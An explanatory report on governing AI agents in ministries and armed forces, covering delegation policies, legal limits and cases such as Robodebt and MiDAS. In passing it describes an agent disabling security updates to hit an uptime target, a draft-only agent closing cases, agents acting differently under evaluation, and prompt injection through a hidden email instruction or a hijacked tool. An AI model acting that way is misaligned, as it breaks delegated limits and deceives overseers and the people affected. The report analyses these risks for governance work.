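# Deploying AI agents in government and defence under binding policy constraints

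## What an AI agent is and what makes a policy constraint mission-critical

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, with limited human direction. Ministries and armed forces now use agents for office work, casework, cyber defence, logistics and support to commanders. Statutes, directives, military orders, secrecy classifications and contracts govern all of this work, and a rule from any of these sources that limits what an agent may do is a policy constraint. Some policy constraints hold even when breaking them would get the job done, and a public body needs good reason to believe an agent will follow them before using it. This is harder to establish than with older software because nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance.

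The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. An OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work with little supervision over long periods. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* counts a single agent as agentic AI in its main text but requires several in its glossary. This report uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, because a welfare office has to satisfy the same law whether one agent handles a claim or five do.

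### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model. A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that responds to text with more text. On its own, the model can only produce output. The other parts of the agent are ordinary software and data.

The instructions are plain-language text that sets out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds the record of the work so far and sometimes material from earlier sessions. Tools are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Developers register each tool with a short plain-language description. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, so careless wording can cause a wrong action. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* gives a deliberately extreme example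 in which a developer describes a pricing tool as a weather forecaster, so the model calls it to predict the weather.

A run is one complete sequence of steps on one task. The software gives the model the goal, the instructions, the list of tools and the record so far. The model proposes an action in a form the software can read, such as a request to look up a person's declared income. The software executes the request and adds the result to the record. The model then receives the updated record and uses the result to propose the next action. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete, a limit stops the run, or a human steps in.

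*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, gives an everyday example. A user asks an agent to file receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the expense. The expense system then flags a hotel charge as above the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy. With the user's consent, it reads the policy and revises the rest of its plan, steps that no programmer scripted. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes the same cycle in a military design. Its agents reason, act and observe in a continuous loop, querying databases and sensors and adjusting their plans to the results.

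The model never acts directly on a payment system or a logistics database. Its output always passes through software that engineers call the harness. The harness can include a policy check, which is software outside the model that allows, blocks or refers each proposed action before it takes effect.

The harness also changes how capable the agent is. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the programming problems in a standard test when it answered directly, and 95.1% when it worked in an iterative loop. With the loop, it outperformed a single attempt by its stronger successor, GPT-4. The deploying body (the ministry, agency, command or unit that uses the agent and answers for it) therefore learns rather little from a test of the model alone.

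Each output in the loop becomes part of the next input, so small variations build up during a run, and the same starting point can lead to quite different sequences of actions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the properties that weaken the assumptions behind established testing.

### How agents differ from chatbots and fixed automation

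According to the Government of Canada, generative AI may describe what should be done, while agentic AI can attempt to do it. If a chatbot misstates a benefit rule in a paragraph it writes for an official, the official may catch the error, but an agent that makes the same error and has write access to the payment system can stop the payment.

The line is gradual, as the Canadian example of scheduling a meeting shows. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next level, it drafts the invitation for approval. Above that, it sends the invitation itself under delegated permission, and at the highest level it monitors people's calendars and reschedules within set limits. IMDA separates two properties that such scales combine. An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is the degree to which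 it can decide how to reach the goal. An agent that follows a detailed procedure but can issue payments has little autonomy and a large action-space, and can do a good deal of harm.

Like an agent, the rule-based automation that governments have used for decades can act, but it follows a fixed path. In the order-processing example in *AI Insights*, conventional software creates the order, adds the items, takes the payment and sends the goods for distribution, always in the sequence a programmer wrote. With enough time, an auditor can read the code and find every path through it. An agent receives a set of capabilities and chooses among them as it runs. As a result, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), behaviour is no longer deterministic, tools are chosen during the run, and the path varies in length.

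Most agents in organisations combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA. According to the British guidance, an agent does not need to work out a sequence of steps that is already known. Where a statute sets the order of steps, a ministry can fix that order in code and use the model for reading and drafting.

### Where policy constraints come from and what forms they take

Statute is the most familiar source of binding constraints. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, sets out the prohibitions and safeguards on automated decision-making in the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's general data protection law. Separate parts of the Data Protection Act 2018 cover law enforcement and the intelligence services, so the same agent would be subject to different rules in a council and in a police force. Directives, which are binding instructions inside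 government, are another source. Canadian departments, for example, must check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies before they use an agent.

Armed forces must also follow orders, including rules of engagement, which state when, where and how they may use force. Classification restricts who may see a piece of information and which networks may carry it. The company that supplies the model or agent may also exclude certain uses in its contract terms. A single task can be subject to constraints from several of these sources. Richard and colleagues sketch a coalition operation in which each ally's agent follows its own country's rules of engagement, classification system and authorisations, while another agent combines the outputs for joint decisions.

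The source of a constraint determines who can change it. Its form determines how anyone can tell whether the agent has kept it.

A prohibition rules out an action, such as deleting a user's record, and software can often check for a violation by inspecting the proposed action. A duty requires an action, often because another action has been taken. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who may read a regulated dataset but must log the access within 60 seconds. Checking compliance with this duty requires a clock and a record, as well as inspection of the action. Public law imposes weightier duties of the same form. According to *Computer says no*, an article on automated decisions, natural justice requires government to give people notice and a chance to contest the decision when it deprives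 them of a fundamental right.

Other constraints limit who may decide. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists payments, entitlements and mass notifications as sensitive actions that a human should approve beforehand. The agent may prepare everything up to the point of approval.

Other standards need judgement, and proportionality is the best known. In civilian law, the test is roughly whether an interference with someone's rights goes further than its purpose justifies. In the law of armed conflict, it is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No property of a database query or an email settles either question. Even an apparently modest standard can be hard to apply. Officials may not act on irrelevant considerations, but if an algorithm flags a benefits claim as probably fraudulent, the claimant may struggle to find out which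 considerations it used. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* raises this problem for machine learning in general, and it also applies to agents.

Some breaches can't be detected by looking at any single action. An agent may be allowed to read a secret stock report and to send email over an open network, but not to include information from the report in such an email. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, none of the usual mechanisms, from access control to human approval, can enforce a rule whose breach depends on earlier steps. This seems too strong for human approval, since an approver could spot the breach if they saw the whole run, though not if they saw only the final email.

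### When a constraint is mission-critical

"Mission-critical" usually describes a capability that an organisation cannot do without. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the term this way. The term needs a different meaning when applied to rules, so in this report a policy constraint is mission-critical if breaching it makes the result unacceptable even if the task succeeds. This is the report's own working definition and has no legal standing.

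The same guidance includes an example in which an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require reboots. The agent succeeds by the measure it was given, since uptime rises, but the system is no longer safe to run.

Under this definition, a constraint is mission-critical if the deploying body would not accept breaches of it in exchange for better performance elsewhere. A ministry might accept clumsily written letters, or a missed target for reply times, if claims move faster overall. It cannot accept three unlawfully stopped payments in exchange for 997 correct ones, and a score of 99.7% would hide those three breaches. The judgement depends on the setting. In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, a service agent that should only draft replies starts closing cases during a surge in demand. The ministry may treat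 this as a fault to correct if staff notice and can reopen the cases within the hour. But if closing a case also stops someone's rent money, reopening it does not fully repair the breach. The deploying body has to decide whether a constraint is mission-critical, and a court or a superior commander may later disagree.

A mission-critical constraint can have exceptions. Joshi and colleagues describe an organisation that forbids the export of regulated data except by an agent holding a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. The agent cannot grant itself this exception, however useful the export would be for the task.

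### What sets public bodies apart

Private companies also deploy agents under binding rules, and banks and hospitals have many of them. But a company may broadly do whatever the law does not forbid, whereas a public body needs a power that the law gives it. Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court said in a speech that administrative law developed partly to keep officials' decisions within the bounds of the law. *The New Machinery of Government*, a report by the Ombudsman of New South Wales to the state's parliament, applies this point to machines. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright concludes from the report that the powers of government agencies are "constitutionally unique", so administrative law is the primary test of any automated system that exercises them. The firm's example is an automated process at Revenue NSW, the state's revenue office, that turned out to be unlawful. Before a public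 body lets an agent take an action, somebody therefore has to be able to point to the rule that allows it, even if no rule forbids it.

People also cannot easily leave a government service. A welfare claimant who dislikes the ministry's agent cannot switch to another ministry, as a bank customer could switch banks. Horton (2025), in *'Agentic AI' wave*, reports that Gavin Freeguard, chairing a panel, said this lack of choice and the high stakes make government different. Market pressure will therefore not correct a bad agent, and the claimant has to rely on appeals, courts and auditors. Meanwhile, an error may deprive a family of its income or keep someone in detention, and in a military operation it may kill people.

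Secrecy weakens outside checking where the stakes are often highest. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military AI and found that these practices could not support broad assurances about how agents behave in service. They note that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out, which leaves much of the checking to internal reviewers with security clearance.

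### The benefits agent and the supply agent

The following sections use two recurring cases. The cases and their rules are invented, but each case resembles something that officials or researchers have described.

The benefits agent works for a welfare ministry. It gathers evidence on claims, drafts decisions and writes to claimants, using tools that let it read claim files, query the tax authority's income records, save draft decisions and send letters. The Government of Canada's list of useful tasks an agent could do includes much the same work, namely checking applications for completeness against eligibility rules and retrieving the relevant files.

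The supply agent works for a joint headquarters, which commands units from more than one service. It tracks stocks and units and proposes reallocations, such as moving fuel from one brigade to another. It has tools to query stock reports and unit readiness, send requests for information and submit proposals to the commander's staff. Richard and colleagues use a very similar force-allocation system as one of their scenarios, and that system proposes changes without waiting for a request.

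Each agent has four constraints that its deploying body treats as mission-critical.

| Agent | Constraint | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | It may not use medical records that the ministry holds for another purpose. | Statute | Prohibition |
| Benefits agent | Before any decision against a claimant, it must send the claimant the evidence and allow time to reply. | Statute | Duty |
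| Benefits agent | Only an authorised official may refuse, reduce or stop a payment. | Directive | Limit on who may decide |
| Benefits agent | Its requests for evidence must be proportionate to the doubt about the claim. | Directive | Standard that needs judgement |
| Supply agent | It may not pass classified information to a person or network without the required clearance. | Classification | Prohibition |
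| Supply agent | Only the commander or a named delegate may approve a reallocation. | Order | Limit on who may decide |
| Supply agent | Every proposal must leave each unit adequate medical supplies for its task. | Order | Standard that needs judgement |
| Supply agent | Nobody may use it to select targets. | Contract with the supplier | Prohibition |

In both cases, the quickest way to finish the task can violate a constraint. The benefits agent would clear its backlog sooner if it drafted refusals before the claimants' deadline to reply. The supply agent could resolve a fuel shortage in minutes by emailing a civilian haulier the location of the unit that needs the fuel.

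## Choosing tasks for an agent in government or the armed forces

How hard it is to keep an agent within its constraints depends first on the task the deploying body chooses for it. Agents already do work ranging from writing memos to defending military networks. Some are in daily use, while others are prototypes or little more than announcements.

### What military agents do now

Anyone who works for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, can build an AI agent. In December 2025 the department opened a platform called GenAI.mil to give service members, civilian staff and contractors commercial AI models for office work and similar tasks. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 were using generative AI nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power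 users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 80,000 had been using commercial AI tools in December 2025, and that nobody yet knew whether the work now being done with the tools was any good.

In spring 2026 the platform gained Agent Designer, a tool based on Google's Gemini model that lets staff make agents without writing code. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff made 103,000 agents in under five weeks and had run 1.1 million sessions with them by mid-April. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so each agent was used about eleven times on average. A popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, so people probably tried many of the others once or twice and then stopped using them.

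Google's own numbers are larger. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page Google sponsored, gives a total of more than half a million agents. Another sponsored page, Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, reports 1.7 million daily users. That is the Pentagon's figure for everyone who had ever used the platform, so "daily" is probably a mistake. Official figures also conflict. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a weekly number higher than the all-time total that another official gave in the same week. These counts also don't show how many of the agents change records or send messages, and how many only draft text.

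When the campaign against Iran began in February 2026, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre and asked for a first version of each tool within 24 hours. According to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), they produced about 33 apps in two weeks, and some remain in use. One searches diplomatic cables for news that affects transport, such as a country closing its airspace. Another summarises the past day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The command's chief data and AI officer gave this estimate of the time saved, which doesn't cover accuracy.

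Army Cyber Command gives its agents work with more at stake. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for narrow jobs such as data engineering. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first worked in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Human operators checked and retrained them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the defence network. By October the task force had planned an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says none of the agents has strayed, though this is the command's own account. The Army is also buying agents to defend its networks under Project Griffin. By October it had narrowed more than 100 company proposals to two.

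Agent Network is further from proven use. The Pentagon announced it in June 2026 as a system whose agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that the system aims to provide options that include new targets "within seconds", and that there are concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them. A launch announcement is not evidence that the options are sound.

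### What the civilian record covers

The United States publishes an inventory of AI uses in federal agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It covers all kinds of AI and does not count agents separately. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, released the latest edition in April 2026. That edition lists about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

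The growth figure depends on the total used for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) starts from a lower total and puts growth at 105%. Some of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and told FedScoop that its reporting had become more complete, with no major change in what it did. But the total also misses many everyday tools, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products together.

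An entry in the inventory may be a plan, a pilot, a working service or a use the agency has already dropped. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status had not got past the pilot stage, and that agencies had retired about 9% of the total. The entries closest to the benefits agent come from the Social Security Administration, which lists 17 uses, about half of its inventory, that support services and benefits processing.

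Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, including how they tested them, how they monitor them and how people can appeal. In 2025, 445 uses fell into this category, about 12% of the total. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in service lacked some of the required information. The agencies may have done the work but not published it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this was possible at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the missing detail left her with much less confidence.

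Measured results can arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an AI assistant that British officials tried between December 2024 and March 2025, but it came out eighteen months after the trial ended. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale, and an evaluation published that late describes a tool that few people would still choose. A more recent British trial of AI found more than 1,300 security flaws in the systems of 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Before giving such a tool the task permanently, a department would also want to know how many of its warnings were false and how many flaws it missed.

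### A procedure for choosing the task

The World Economic Forum warned in *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) that governments may fund the wrong projects and start pilots that never grow if they don't know where agents help most. The following procedure for avoiding this combines steps from guidance for officials, in rough order.

**Some tasks don't need an agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider dropping low-value processes before automating them. If a ministry asks claimants for a document that the tax authority already holds, dropping the request is safer than building an agent to chase the document. Ordinary automation is enough where the steps are known in advance. The Government of Canada says a department should also check whether a similar agent already exists elsewhere in government. The computing an agent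 needs matters too. According to Harper, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that computing capacity was running short and that models should be the right size for their purpose.

**An agent's task should be one that people can define and check.** The Canadian guide restricts agents to work with clearly defined outcomes, explicit limits on decisions, a designated person who is accountable, and risks that staff can test and monitor. It says agents bring the most value on tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable. Some tasks that can be checked are still unsuitable, because if checking a draft takes an official as long as writing it, the agent saves time only when the official skips the check.

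**Organisations should divide a task into actions and examine each one.** "Processing a claim" is too broad to assess as a whole because it includes both reading a file, which harms nobody, and stopping a payment, which may leave someone unable to pay rent. Four properties of each action matter.

The deploying body should first ask who would lose what if the agent made an error, and how often the error could repeat before anyone noticed, because an agent can send a wrong letter to thousands of people as easily as to one. Having a human make the final decision does not necessarily make the consequence low, but OMB's rules leave room to treat it that way, since a use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Brookings also matched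 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including one that helps sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases the agency's reason was the "principal basis" test. Friedler prefers to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is the better test for choosing an agent's tasks because an agent that picks which documents an official sees has shaped the official's decision.

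Staff can restore an overwritten record from a backup, but they can't unsend a letter. The Government of Canada recommends a legal review to find tasks that are inappropriate for an agent because its actions can't be fully reversed or the law doesn't allow them to be. It also says that any action that changes a system should wait for human confirmation unless its expected impact is demonstrably low and it is trivial to reverse.

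The sensitivity of the data is separate from either of these, since an agent that changes nothing can still disclose information. One example in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* is turning images of controlled unclassified information into memos. Such information is not secret, but law or government policy still protects it. A leak of the images would be permanent, even though mistakes in the memo may be easy to correct.

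The last of the four is the need for judgement. An agent can check whether an application is complete, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline takes judgement. Under the Canadian guide, agents pass ambiguous or borderline files to human decision-makers for full review. This works only if the agent recognises such files, so the deploying body needs to test that ability as well as the agent's work on easy files.

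Choosing a task includes counting the staff available to review the agent's work, because many task plans depend on human checks that nobody has staffed. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture considers keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the benefits agent drafts 2,000 decisions a week and a proper check takes ten minutes, the checks take 333 hours, which is the full working week of nine officials. A ministry that can spare only three officials has to choose a smaller task.

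One bad enough answer is a reason to withhold the action from the agent, even when the other answers are good, so the answers should not be combined into a single score. For example, an agent that handles only public data and needs no judgement can still do unacceptable harm if its one tool permanently deletes records.

### Autonomy, agency and the delegation policy

Once the deploying body has written down the agent's actions, it can limit the agent's agency, its autonomy, or both. Agency here means what IMDA calls the action-space, and autonomy means the freedom to act without approval. It helps to distinguish the two because everyday usage mixes them, and even the Canadian guide describes systems as gaining agency when they gain autonomy.

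An agent that searches a public register all night unsupervised has high autonomy but very little agency. An agent that can issue payments, but only after an official approves each one, has low autonomy but considerable agency. The payment agent can do great harm if the official approves payments without checking them, whereas the search agent cannot do such harm even when unsupervised.

Removing a tool reduces an agent's agency, and the limit holds even when nobody is paying attention. An approval step reduces its autonomy instead, but depends on how well the person approving checks each request. An organisation that is short of reviewers should therefore reduce agency first.

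An agent can sometimes do more than its list of tools suggests. In the Canadian case study, the service agent could close cases because the ticketing system automatically marked them as resolved after certain reply and routing actions. Someone needs to find out what each tool triggers in connected systems.

A delegation policy is the document that records these choices. It states what the agent may do, on whose authority and under what conditions. The Canadian guide has no template under that name, but its advice supplies most of the contents:

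- the purpose of the agent, and the tasks it must leave alone;
- the data it may read and the tools it may use, with caps on how much and how fast;
- a permission level for each action, such as "read only" or "draft only", which users can also see in plain language;
- a named owner who answers for the agent's results, a deputy for absences, and the person who receives referrals;
- what happens when the owner leaves, which should be that the agent stops until someone else formally takes over;
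- whether the agent may create further agents, for which the owner is then also answerable;
- how staff stop the agent from outside and reverse what it has done;
- the changes that reopen the policy, among them new tools, new data and new law.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that any authority one agent passes to another should have an expiry date, and that no agent should be able to change its own permissions. The policy can't give an agent powers that the deploying body lacks or that the law reserves for a particular official.

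Both limits can loosen with experience. The six agencies recommend that organisations extend access and autonomy in phases, and withdraw them after failures. Eubank says Army Cyber Command treats each agent like a new human operator who is allowed to do only so much, then loosens the restrictions as the agent learns. A delegation policy makes this safer because someone has to sign each extension. Without one, permissions tend to grow as people make small additions for convenience.

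### The six agencies' advice and the American drive for speed

In May 2026 the six cyber agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of the two American signatories, the National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense. By then the department was urging three million people to build agents and had suggested using protected information as material for those agents.

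The agencies base their case on how agents fail. An agent has the weaknesses of its underlying language model, so an instruction hidden in an incoming email may redirect it, and its tools let it act on that instruction. Tests provide limited assurance because agents may behave differently during evaluation, and the relevant standards and security products are immature. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, staff may be unable to tell afterwards which one caused it.

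In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and so gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. A deploying body will underrate the risk of this task if it considers only the agent's own errors. It should also consider what an enemy or a fraudster could do with the agent's permissions.

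American officials cite competition as a reason to adopt AI. Army officials say that adversaries already use it against the United States and that it is too powerful to set aside. Graham reports that Stanley called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for slower AI development. Speed matters in cyber defence because an attack run by software may finish before a human team has met to discuss it. Transportation Command's chief data and AI officer similarly says that in logistics, seeing a problem early leaves more ways to solve it. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy sets out projects with deadlines based on this reasoning, including Agent Network.

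The argument from speed is strongest where an opponent sets the pace. In those cases, keeping agents out is also a risk, and the six agencies' rule does not account for it. But the argument justifies much less than the department has used it to justify. An adversary gains nothing if a memo based on protected information takes an afternoon to write. Urgency also does not make an agent more likely to follow its rules, and an agent that quickly sends a unit's location to the wrong network helps the opponent.

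Taken literally, the six agencies' advice to keep agents to "non-sensitive" tasks excludes most of what a military headquarters does and nearly all casework, since a claim file is full of personal data. The agencies seem to know that organisations will go further. They acknowledge at the start of their guidance that agents already support mission-critical capabilities in defence, and they later recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everybody kept to low-risk tasks. The advice makes most sense as a starting position that a deploying body may leave for stated reasons, one action at a time. Army Cyber Command followed that pattern when it moved from a sandbox to a live network under human checks, although a military network is not a low-risk setting.

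### Tasks for the benefits agent and the supply agent

Neither invented agent passes the six agencies' test, because one reads people's income records and the other reads secret stock reports. A ministry that followed the advice strictly could still use an agent to answer officials' questions about published benefit rules, and a headquarters could have an agent make plans for made-up units in an exercise. Both are sensible first uses. A senior official or commander should decide whether to go further and record the reasons in the delegation policy.

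The ministry can first remove the parts of the benefits agent's job that don't need an agent. A fixed program can check that a form is complete and fetch the income record for each open claim. The agent would then read letters and payslips in many formats, identify where they conflict, and write drafts. These tasks are repetitive, and an official can check a draft against its evidence fairly quickly if the draft cites the documents it relies on.

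Letters are the difficult case because even a seemingly harmless request for evidence may start a deadline, and a frightened claimant may withdraw a valid claim before anyone corrects a mistaken request. Deciding whether a request is proportionate also takes judgement. The ministry therefore has an official approve every letter at first. It might later let the agent send simple acknowledgements without approval, since the claimant doesn't have to act on them.

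A simple alert can report that a unit's fuel has fallen below a set level. The supply agent is worth using when the headquarters has to compare many units, routes and forecasts at once. The argument for speed has some force here, but only for gathering and comparing the information. The commander or a named delegate still decides whether to move a lorry convoy, because even if one sent to the wrong brigade turns round, the fuel arrives a day late and the vehicles have been exposed twice. The agent's requests for information can also reveal plans. For example, a sudden request for the fuel stocks of every unit near one river crossing suggests where an operation will take place.

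The two delegation policies might set the following permissions.

| Agent | Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | Read the claim file | Alone | It changes nothing, and the tool cannot reach medical records held for another purpose |
| Benefits agent | Query income records | Alone, for open claims only | The data are sensitive, so the limit is on whose records it can see |
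| Benefits agent | Save a draft decision | Alone | An official can discard the draft |
| Benefits agent | Send a letter | After approval | The claimant may act on it before a correction arrives |
| Benefits agent | Refuse, reduce or stop a payment | No tool | A directive reserves this for an authorised official |
| Supply agent | Query stocks and readiness | Alone, on the classified network | It changes nothing, and the data stay where they are |
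| Supply agent | Send a request for information | After approval | The request may reveal a plan |
| Supply agent | Submit a proposal to the staff | Alone | Staff check medical supplies, and nothing moves without the commander's approval |
| Supply agent | Order a movement | No tool | An order reserves approval for the commander or a delegate |
| Supply agent | Select a target | No tool | The supplier's contract forbids it |

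The headquarters also has to decide what happens if the agent finds a shortage at three in the morning, when the delegate is asleep. If waiting until dawn could leave a unit without fuel, the headquarters needs a second delegate for the night shift, because letting the agent approve its own proposal would break an order.

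## Finding the legal limits on civilian government agents

A deploying body's lawyers have to find the legal limits on an agent before anyone signs its delegation policy. They need to settle five questions, in this order:

1. Does the law let a machine take this decision, or prepare it?
2. What hearing and what reasons does the body owe the person affected?
3. Which data may it use?
4. What must it record?
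5. Who answers for the result?

If the answer to the first question is no, the agent can't take that action, however well it performs. These questions aren't new, and governments got several of them badly wrong in the 2010s with much simpler software.

### Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing, the software would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, and her honest reports would look false. If she couldn't find old payslips to explain the difference, the welfare agency would demand that she repay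 the supposed debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The scheme broke the social security statute. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so a yearly average was not evidence that anyone owed money, as the government conceded in a test case in November 2019. Australian law already let the department use computers to make social security decisions, but those decisions still had to be based on evidence.

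An agent that can read payslips has less need for a crude average, but it may still produce one. A language model told to complete a file with a missing payslip can estimate the income, present the estimate as a finding, and do it differently in the next case. Robodebt applied one formula to everybody, so one test case could end the scheme, but estimates that vary from case to case would be harder to find.

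In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, software selected applications for review, but staff made the decisions. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning risk model for the selection, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error such as a missing receipt. The government at first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered and has since recognised more than 40,000 victims, though the model did not select all of them. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

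The Dutch data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The demands for full repayment also broke the proportionality requirement, although the country's highest administrative court accepted them until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had always left room to consider each family's circumstances. An agent makes the discrimination more likely because a language model reads names, birthplaces and imperfect Dutch in every letter. It could treat similar families differently even if nobody listed nationality as an indicator, leaving no variable for an auditor to find.

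Michigan went furthest in removing staff from fraud decisions. In October 2013 its unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked, and recorded fraud if no satisfactory answer came within about ten days. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect them. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 it reviewed in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings.

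Claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a real chance to respond first. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could sue the state for damages on that ground, and the state settled for $20 million. An agent could write clearer questions than MiDAS did, and might notice that nobody had opened the account for a year. But if the state still treats silence as guilt, the agent will send more accusations, and more convincing ones. The 44% figure is a reason to be cautious about adding a human to such a process, because staff who start from the software's accusation often just confirm it.

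### Whether a machine may take or prepare the decision

When a statute gives a power to a minister or an official, the rule on delegation allows only that person, or someone they may lawfully authorise, to use it. British courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that civil servants may act for their minister, but a program is not a civil servant, so some legislatures have passed laws that expressly cover software. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament had fixed programs in mind, and a ministry would want firmer authority before relying on that section to use a language model that chooses its own steps.

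Without such authority, the output may have no legal effect at all. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to waive most of the interest a taxpayer owed. He paid the sum stated in the letter. The tax office then said it had never decided to waive the interest, and a majority of the court agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. A benefits agent that writes to thousands of claimants could leave many of them relying on letters that have no legal effect.

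If the law reserves a decision for an official, an agent may usually still prepare it, but the rule against fettered discretion limits how the official uses the draft. Under this rule, where a statute leaves a choice open, the decision-maker may follow a policy but must remain willing to depart from it. In *British Oxygen* (1970), Britain's highest court accepted a ministry's policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, provided the ministry would listen to anyone with something new to say. If an agent is instructed to draft a refusal whenever a form is 14 days late, and the official signs whatever it drafts, this process breaks the rule because nobody has considered why the form was late.

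Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat legal requirements as hard limits on the two things a deploying body can adjust, an agent's autonomy and its agency. A law that reserves a decision for a human limits the agent's autonomy, while one that bars access to a database limits its agency. They add that an official's approval doesn't make an action easier to undo.

### The hearing and the reasons

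Due process is the American term for what other countries call natural justice or procedural fairness. It requires notice, a chance to answer and an unbiased decision-maker. The extent of the hearing required varies. The US Supreme Court required a full hearing before a state stopped welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but not before the government stopped disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In *Mathews*, the Court set out three factors to weigh: how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and what the extra procedure would cost the government.

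Agents affect two of the three. If nobody has measured how often the agent's drafts are wrong, the ministry can't argue that the risk of a mistake is low. The ministry will also struggle to argue that proper notice costs too much if its agent can assemble a claimant's evidence and draft a notice in a minute.

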